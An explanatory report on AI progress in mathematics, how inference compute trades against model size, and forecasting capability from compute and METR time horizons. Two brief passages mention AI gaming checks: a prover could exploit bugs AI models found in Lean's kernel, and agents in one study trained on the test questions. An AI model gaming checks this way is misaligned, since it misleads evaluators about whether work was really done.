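Progress since 2025 on questions with known answers has been too fast for added training compute to explain. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, consists of research-level problems with answers a computer can check. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%.

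That is a nearly 800-fold rise in the odds of a right answer. In data collected by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds by about 2.2, so a rise of this size would take more than eight tenfold increases. At fivefold a year, training compute grows less than tenfold in 14 months. The calculation is crude because their figure comes from a different exam and from models that did not reason at length, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain. Better training methods and longer reasoning must have contributed most of the gain.

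Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows whether a proof exists or how long it is. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their systems were still some distance from helping with them. According to Williams, the first somewhat famous open problem settled by an AI model was a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026. The companies have given enough information to compare the costs of some of the results that followed. The last column uses $50 per million output tokens, the public price of both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

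| Result in 2026 | Output tokens | Cost at public prices |
|---|---|---|
| Better bound on the zeros of the zeta function (August) | 31 million | $1,550 |
| Formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (August) | 6 billion | $300,000 |
| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | 130 billion | $6.5 million |

Navier–Stokes took about 4,000 times as many tokens as the zeta result. Tokens are only a proxy for compute, because the number of operations per token depends on the size of an unreleased model.

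Some open problems are cheaper to solve than their history suggests. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. OpenAI solved each for less than $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model. Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If nine in ten attempts failed, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, which is still less than a month's spending on many research grants.

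The zeta result shows that failed attempts add to the compute needed to find a proof. The zeta function's zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial ones lie on a single line. An Anthropic model raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 unsuccessful ideas before it coordinated about 60 copies to pursue the one that worked. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request to tackle the hypothesis itself.

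### Splitting the work on Fermat and Navier–Stokes

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, so Anthropic's agents had to write out every detail in Lean rather than discover a proof. They finished in 11 days. According to Anthropic's project report, the agents worked from a shared map of theorems, where each entry was one statement and its proof. The map grew to 29,511 theorems, at an average of about 200,000 tokens each.

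The project applied lemmas on a very large scale. Each theorem was a manageable search, so the search effort added up instead of multiplying. Good organization mattered as well as good lemmas. The Next Web reports that in a first attempt the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. The failed runs still supplied about 7% of the lines that a person would count as real content. The project is weaker evidence about discovery, because mathematicians had already worked out how to divide the proof.

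For Navier–Stokes, the agents had to find the intermediate results themselves. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluids can break down, so that a smoothly moving fluid reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that this can happen, and also gave them easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and settled one of these, the same question for a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution and passed the best ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down 88 hours after the start.

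A blind search could not have done this with the same number of tokens. If every token were a complete proof step and each state had only two options, 130 billion tokens would cover all proofs of up to about 36 steps. The large number of tokens helped because the agents were already good at choosing steps, and it let them pursue many approaches at once.

It is harder to say whether so many agents were necessary, because OpenAI describes no smaller run that also started from the easier result, and it switched to a better version of the model partway through. The total cost was also higher than the table suggests. The agents used 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, which Willison (2026) prices at $15 million in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put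 the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

The version of the Navier-Stokes problem that OpenAI solved allows an outside force on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with AI models on related problems for almost a year, announced a stronger result.

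### Long proofs and short ones

In October, OpenAI released a large batch of results. Williams counts 706, while Torres (2026), in issue *No. 035* of a newsletter on AI in science, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report of 377, most of them from a single prompt. Proving the Riemann hypothesis took Alpöge months of repeated work with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. There seems to be no public figure for the compute. Choosing where to search seems to have mattered a great deal, though this is based on one participant's recollection.

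A large part of the Riemann proof's 17 million lines may be background mathematics, so its length is not clear evidence that sheer volume of search produced it. Claude used 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles and Richard Taylor proved in about 130 pages by relying on earlier work. The Riemann proof likewise starts from Lean's standard library, so it has to include any later mathematics it needs that the library lacks. Torres quotes a number theorist who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Written versions also ran to more than 250,000 pages, so the argument may be badly compressed.

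Aenugu expects something like this from machines. People have small working memories and find long calculations tedious, which pushes them to invent concepts that make proofs short. An AI system that can write billions of tokens has less need for such concepts, so it may settle a problem without producing the ideas that would reduce the compute needed for the next one. Williams thinks it is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof contains such ideas.

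Mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody has read because checking it takes no insight. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, report that dozens of people compiled the proof within a day. Two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs confirmed that every step is valid. Using several programs mattered because AI models had found a string of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers earlier in the year, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). In theory, a prover could exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen one try this unprompted, but had just built a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

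Twelve days later, Anthropic posted a proof of only five pages on the invariant subspace problem. In ordinary space, every rotation leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether something similar is true in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. There, it concerns whether every linear transformation that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that Claude constructed a transformation for which no such subspace exists.

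The length of a finished proof is a poor measure of the compute used to produce it. Those five pages leave out every construction that failed, and Anthropic does not seem to have published how many there were. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is thousands of times longer, but the agents that wrote it started from an argument already known to work.

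## Can longer reasoning make up for a weaker model?

A model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it if given enough inference compute. It can use that compute to make many separate attempts in parallel, or one longer attempt in which each step builds on earlier ones. Either approach can let a small model match a larger one on some problems, but parallel attempts only help if there is a way to pick out the right answer.

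### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of solving it. If each has a 0.01% chance, an even chance takes 6,931 attempts.

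| Attempts | Problem with p = 1% | Problem with p = 0.01% | Mixed set of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 56% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10% | 89% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 94% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 97% |

The mixed set is invented. In it, the share of problems with a success chance below x is x^0.3. This means a quarter of the problems have a chance below 1%, and about one in sixteen has a chance below 0.01%.

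On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, every further 100 attempts cut the chance of failure by nearly two-thirds. Across the mixed set, the unsolved share follows a power law and only halves with each tenfold increase in attempts. After k attempts, the model has solved most problems whose success chance per attempt is well above 1/k and few of those well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with a success chance below 1/k, which is k^(−0.3) in this set.

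*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) found a power law like this in real data, which puzzled people who expected exponential gains. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained it by proving that, under mild conditions, −log(coverage) falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of problems with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. In data from the Pythia family of small language models on 128 competition math problems, each problem followed the exponential formula, the average followed a power law, and the success chances had the predicted tail of very hard problems.

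The result is about probability, so newer models don't make it outdated, although they do raise p. In simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the usual error by first fitting the distribution of p instead of extrapolating the coverage curve. But the power law may not hold as attempts increase. If the hardest problem in a set has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, a few thousand attempts will solve nearly every problem. A problem with no chance of success will stay unsolved however many attempts are made.

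The last few problems take a great deal of compute to solve. In the mixed set, going from 10,000 to 100,000 attempts per problem solves about three more problems in every hundred. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same plateau in practice, where each new problem often takes exponentially more compute once a model has solved the easy ones.

### When 32 attempts solved nothing

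*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much extra attempts help on program-generated math problems at graded levels of complexity. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini each got up to 32 attempts at each problem. With more attempts, the share of problems solved at least once rose towards 100% at low levels but stayed at zero at level 6.

According to the paper's text, these problems were about distributing letters among identical containers, though a caption names a geometry puzzle. A solver that stores and reuses intermediate results needs only 36 of them to answer one level-6 problem, so the models had plenty of room to write out the solution.

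If every level-6 problem had a 1% success chance per attempt, 32 attempts would have solved more than a quarter of them, so the true chance must have been far lower. Sun and colleagues stopped at 64 attempts because of their budget, and they speculate that more attempts would not have helped. The data can't show whether they are right, because at a success chance of 0.01%, 64 attempts would solve fewer than one problem in a hundred, but 10,000 would solve most of them.

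DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning may help explain why the chance fell so low. On problems about the rank of a matrix, the model spent about 65% of its reasoning on actual calculation at level 1 but less than 40% at level 7, where it spent more on guesses about the answer. Its calculations were, if anything, more accurate at the higher levels.

All four models date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that GPT-5 and o3 still struggled most with recursive problems, where the number of states grows exponentially. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) also reports an abrupt drop in performance as problems get more complex. Later models can handle much more complex Blocksworld problems before their performance drops. They have probably passed OMEGA's level 6 too, but they may well fail in the same way at a higher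 level.

### Picking out the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is right, but a right answer is only useful if someone can pick it out. In theorem proving, Lean's kernel checks each proof, so a prover can usefully make thousands of attempts at one problem. Without a verifier, people often take the most common answer. This works only if the most common answer is right, which is unlikely when each attempt has a 1% chance of being right.

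A verifier that makes occasional mistakes can be nearly useless on hard problems. Suppose each attempt has a 0.01% chance of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. In a million attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and about 10,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 1% chance of being right, however many attempts the model makes.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost at this stage. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks. In 457 of the 500 model-task pairs, at least one of the three programs was correct.

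| How they chose among the three programs | Right submissions, of 500 |
|---|---|
| The same model read all three and named one | 376 |
| As above, but with the first program as a fallback if the model named none | 437 |
| They ran the examples supplied with the task and kept the program that passed the most | 453 |

The supplied examples were only a partial test, since hidden tests decided whether a program was correct. Using them still identified a correct program in almost every case where one existed, and cost 12% to 49% less than asking the model. Much of the model's poor result came from cases where it failed to name any program, so the result reflects the software around the model as much as the model's judgment.

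Math problems don't come with such examples. Across 292 sets of three answers, asking the model to choose one led to 186 right submissions and a majority vote led to 182, a difference well within the margin of error. One model, Qwen3-Next, found a right answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a right answer to only 30.

### What a model can compute in one pass

Separate attempts help less when a problem needs many steps in sequence. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone lists a thousand swaps and asks where the ball ends up. The simplest method is to update the ball's position after each swap.

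A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. The number is the same whether the model has to track a ball through ten swaps or a thousand. Each layer processes all the tokens in the text at once, so a pass does many computations in parallel but few in sequence. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, it can read that on the next pass, so each pass has to handle only one swap. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

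Theorists make the idea precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the main theorems, which depend on how many steps the model writes for an input of length n.

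| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any task that a machine with fixed memory can do in one read-through, such as tracking the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

These theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows, and that the model stores numbers with about log n bits of precision. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that the written steps add the abilities in the last two rows. The proof uses a slightly idealized transformer, which gives equal weight to all the best-matching positions in the text and normalizes its internal numbers in a slightly unusual way. This transformer can imitate a simple computer, writing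 one token for each step. To read a memory cell, it looks back to the last step at which the computer visited that cell.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. The transformer needs only a constant number of bits of precision, though each input length may need a different transformer. They also trained small transformers on three tasks that seem to require sequential work, one of which was to combine a series of rearrangements, like the cup swaps. A few layers were enough when the transformers wrote out steps, but without those steps they needed many layers or failed altogether.

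The claim that no transformer can track the cups in one pass rests on a conjecture, because it is still an open question whether TC⁰ equals P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the first limits on multi-layer language models that don't depend on a conjecture. Those limits vary with the model's width, its precision and its number of attention heads, the parts that retrieve information from earlier text.

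The limits also concern inputs that grow without bound while the model stays the same. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can tell whether a path leads from one point in a network to another if its depth grows as log n, where n is the input length. Roughly, each round of layers can join two stretches of path, doubling the distance covered, and 20 doublings cover a path of a million steps. A real model with dozens of layers could therefore follow quite long paths in one pass if it learned this method in training, which the theorems don't address.

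With a polynomial number of written reasoning steps, a transformer can solve only problems in P. Unless P equals NP, a transformer, like any other program, would need more than polynomially many steps to solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

### One long chain or many short ones

Suppose a traveller must choose between two unmarked roads at each of 20 junctions, and one road is always twice as long as the other. A chain of reasoning with just enough steps for the shortest route reaches the end only if it picks the shorter road all 20 times, which happens about once in a million attempts. A chain twice as long always reaches the end, because even the longest route is only twice as long as the shortest.

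*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves results of this kind for deciding which of two places a starting point connects to. One chain of polynomial length can always find the answer, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is barely more accurate than guessing at random. The proof assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with memory proportional to log n. For chains of more than constant length, the paper uses a simplified model in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point. In that model, on a network much like the route above, the number of short chains needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

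The same trade-off appeared in a small transformer trained for the task and in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Over part of the range, making up for slightly shorter chains required many more of them. The result probably carries over to newer models because it depends on the structure of the problem, but it applies only to problems with that structure.

Asking a model to answer the same question again after seeing its earlier answers is also sequential, but it works much less well. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that independent attempts did better than the same number of sequential ones on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a US math competition, and on 167 programming problems.

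Researchers tested three explanations for why independent attempts do better than a series of attempts. One is that independent attempts benefit from a vote or a test that picks the final answer, but giving the series the same benefit didn't close the gap. Another is that the series makes the model read a longer input, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each problem hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, which went from 62.2% to 63.2%.

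The remaining explanation, that models explore less once they have seen an earlier answer, fits best. On the programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning shrank to an average of less than 2,000 tokens late in the series, and it often returned nearly the same program. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer twice in a row with almost identical working.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones haven't clearly done better. When Yang and colleagues had models criticize and revise their answers to 60 math problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose from 46 to 48, while Qwen3-Next's fell from 31 to 30.

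### Finding an approach and carrying it out

Whether to continue an attempt or start again depends on what is holding the model back. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, split the work on a proof into discovering an approach and executing it. They divide compute into blocks of 200,000 tokens. If a model discovers a workable approach in any given block with probability α, and finishes the proof within m blocks of discovery with probability ε(m), its chance of success after K blocks is

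s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ · ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

Each term covers discovery in block k, which leaves K − k + 1 blocks to finish, including k. If the model always finishes in the block where it finds the approach, the formula reduces to the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ, so dividing the compute differently has no effect. In other cases the effect can be large. The table assumes eight blocks of compute and a 10% chance of discovery in each block.

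| Division of the compute | Execution always finishes in the same block | Execution takes two blocks | Same block, but half the approaches are dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt of 8 blocks | 57% | 52% | 28% |
| 2 attempts of 4 blocks | 57% | 47% | 31% |
| 4 attempts of 2 blocks | 57% | 34% | 33% |
| 8 attempts of 1 block | 57% | 0% | 34% |

One long attempt is better when the model is slow to carry out a solution, but starting again is better when it may hit a dead end, because we assume in the table that the model sticks with the first approach it finds.

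To measure execution separately from finding an approach, Hasan and colleagues gave four models a correct proof sketch of at most 25 words for each of 57 Olympiad problems. Each model attempted every problem three times, making 171 runs per model. GPT-5.5 finished 162 of them within one block and 168 within eight, so nearly all its difficulty lay in finding an approach. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so extra compute helped it a lot even when it had been given the approach.

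They then used only the sketch runs and some one-block attempts to predict how many problems each model would solve without a sketch in one eight-block attempt. For GPT-5.5, the coverage formula was typically off by 2.4 runs out of 171. For Opus, it was off by 7.2, while a version of their own formula was off by 2.9. The method failed in one test of Muse Spark 1.2, with four attempts of two blocks each, where it predicted 78.5 successes and the model had 93.

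A language model graded the proofs. Olympiad medallists checked 50 of them and agreed with its grades on 48. The balance between discovery and execution may be different in newer models, but the same two measurements would show whether it is.

In the August 2026 study *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ten hours and four graphics processors to train a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) for various tests. The agent didn't go back and look for another approach. For AIME 2025, about 14 million additional tokens in the best run led to one more right answer, which could easily be chance.

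The tokens went into writing code and planning training runs, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model reasons for longer about an AIME problem. The small model had plenty of room to improve, since its developer's trained version solves ten of the 30 problems. On grade-school word problems, which are easier, about 90% of the improvement also came in the first half of the tokens, and the last 11 million or so added 2.1 percentage points.

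Lim and colleagues attribute this to agents committing to a training strategy at the start. In 1,338 recorded runs, several agents changed strategy in only 2.1% of the steps from one training experiment to the next. When a second agent reviewed the work and made suggestions, the main agent adopted all 22 that refined its strategy and none of the 21 that would have replaced it. A single instruction from a person to switch strategies halfway through a run raised the final score by up to 17 percentage points with the same remaining budget, so the agent could carry out a different strategy but hadn't chosen to try one.

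It is unclear whether newer models have overcome this. The researchers tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but went back to Opus 4.6 because the newer models' results varied too much between runs or because the agents trained on the test questions.

### A cheap model with more compute against an expensive one

Yang and colleagues also gave their five inexpensive models up to four times the normal budget and compared them with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the average cost per task and the best result from the inexpensive models, which always came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

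| Tasks | Flash's best method | Flash | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 competition math problems | Three answers, then choosing one | 52 right, $0.176 | 57 right, $0.103 |
| 100 programming tasks | One answer | 99 right, $0.013 | 93 right, $0.028 |
| 160 tasks in everyday apps | Two plans, then carrying out one | 82 right, $0.020 | 148 right, $0.097 |
| 30 tasks on a computer's command line | One attempt | 3 right, $0.307 | 13 right, $1.930 |

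Extra compute raised Flash's math score from 46 to 52, but Flash still solved fewer problems than Opus and at that point cost more. At the off-peak price, which is about half the regular price, Flash cost slightly less than Opus. In programming, Flash led Opus without the extra compute, but the lead disappeared when the researchers installed a software library that Opus's programs needed.

Extra compute is harder to use well on the tasks in apps and on the command line, because actions have lasting effects and an agent can't discard a bad attempt. None of the methods raised the average score of the inexpensive models on these tasks. Having Flash review its own work every two steps cut its score on the app tasks from 78 to 55. Some of the other models often failed to produce a usable plan, so their results don't show whether comparing plans would help a model that can produce them.

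Parallel attempts can use far more than four times the normal budget. *PaCoRe* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that used about two million tokens per problem and scored 94.5% on HMMT 2025, a math competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5. In each round, the smaller model runs many chains of reasoning in parallel and condenses their findings into short messages, which the next round builds on.

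Here, inference compute made up for a smaller model, adding ability that a law based on training compute would not capture. But the gain depended on training the model to combine the messages. On a programming test, a comparable small model without that training gained nothing from the extra compute. The trained model also matched only a leading model of 2025, not those of late 2026.

Developers who expect users to make many attempts at each question can plan for it before training. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts with the same inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates how best to divide compute between training and repeated attempts. As its title indicates, the best choice is to train a model on more data than would be ideal for one attempt per question. In Hex, too, the best balance between training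 and search depended on how much the system would be used.

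## Can capability be forecast from compute?

To forecast capability from compute, forecasters first project how much training compute developers will have. They then multiply it by the expected gain from better algorithms to get "effective compute", the amount a developer would need to get the same result with an earlier year's algorithms. Finally, they estimate what a system trained with that much effective compute could do.

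The first step has the best data, because chip orders and building sites show how much compute is coming a year or two ahead. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 225-fold in two years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, it grows 2,500-fold.

The last step is the weakest, because a scaling law predicts loss and nobody knows what loss a system needs to replace a programmer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tried to bridge this gap using the length of coding tasks a model can complete. In its first forecasting model, the group estimated how long those tasks must be before a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*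 that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster cut the required task length from three years of human work to one. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, that change alone makes the forecast date 11 months earlier.

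### Time horizons

The data on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about six times per task and fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

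where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The model's ability sets α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. It also reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

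METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an employee who knows the code. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, and models do worse on messier tasks. In METR's sense, a long task is one where each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them.

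Long horizons are also imprecise. In the suite that METR (2026) adopted in January, only 31 of 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent horizons fell by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Forecasters can therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon.

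Even people close to the data have trouble judging the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original guess, although METR measured it on different tasks.

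### If the failure rate is constant

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simple rule might describe how success falls with length. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon, so each added horizon length halves the chance of success. This is the earlier formula for a task that fails at the first mistake, with hours in place of steps. For a horizon of 27 hours it gives:

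| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 4.1 hours | 90% |
| 8.7 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% |
| 81 hours | 12.5% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 1.6% |

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then about nine months from now models will be able to complete half of month-long tasks. Reaching 90% would take ten months longer than reaching 50%, and reaching 99% would take 22 months longer. A forecast for work where failures are expensive should therefore be a year or two later than one based on the 50% horizon.

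The rule is less convincing as an explanation of why models fail. If failures were random slips, a model with a 50% chance of success would get the same result in all six runs only 3% of the time. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all runs had the same result in 83% of all sets of runs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the variation in success evidently comes from differences between tasks, so trying again helps less than the rule implies.

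Success may also fall off more slowly on very long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, as in one version of METR's curve, a model has a 9% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its horizon. Under a constant failure rate, the chance is 0.1%. Forecasts about year-long projects depend heavily on which curve is right, and no suite has tasks long enough to test them.

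### Does human time measure difficulty?

Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks take people. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship stays straight beyond 30 hours, where the current tasks end.

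Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's published trend. The steady rise in ability therefore doesn't depend on the conversion, which is needed only to express ability in hours. Outside software, the conversion can be unreliable. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

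Human time does not measure computational difficulty either. Moving a 20-disc Towers of Hanoi by hand takes 12 days at one move a second, but a program of a few lines can list the moves almost at once. On a problem where both people and machines have to try all 2ⁿ settings, a tenfold longer time horizon adds only 3.3 to n, so horizons could grow tenfold a year while the largest solvable instance barely changed. METR's tasks are mostly engineering, where people spend the hours reading, writing and repairing code, and complexity theory gives no growth rate for that work.

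People disagree about whether the horizons carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from general test scores that the best models of September 2026 should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is his own reconstruction, unrelated to METR's 27 hours. OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work implied horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. Much of that gap came from comparing different models. With the models matched, the horizons estimated from test scores were 33 and 41 times as long as those implied by the companies' data.

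Those ratios are still large, but an 80% horizon is an unreliable measure for real work. If a fifth of requests are impossible as stated, because a file is missing or the question has no answer, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection himself.

Other evidence also suggests a gap but doesn't measure its size. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so time horizons on checkable tasks are probably longer than those on other tasks.

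### What slower compute growth would do

If spending on chips grows more slowly, the effect on horizons depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Algorithms might keep improving at the same rate, but if researchers need growing compute to find and exploit better ones, progress slows in proportion. The table shows both cases for a rise in the 50% horizon from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, or about a working year. The calculations assume that horizons depend only on effective compute and that algorithms now improve 10-fold a year.

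| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (recent trend) | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 3.6 times (training runs stop getting longer) | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.5 times (chip sales set the pace) | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.49 times (spending stops growing) | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |

Flat spending would delay the milestone by less than a year in one case and by more than five years in the other. The evidence that some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale supports the second column of dates, but probably only in part, because researchers find many improvements with little compute.

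Developers may also be unable to repeat some of the recent gains. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets a 50-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, on top of any growth in its total compute, but it can do so only once. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

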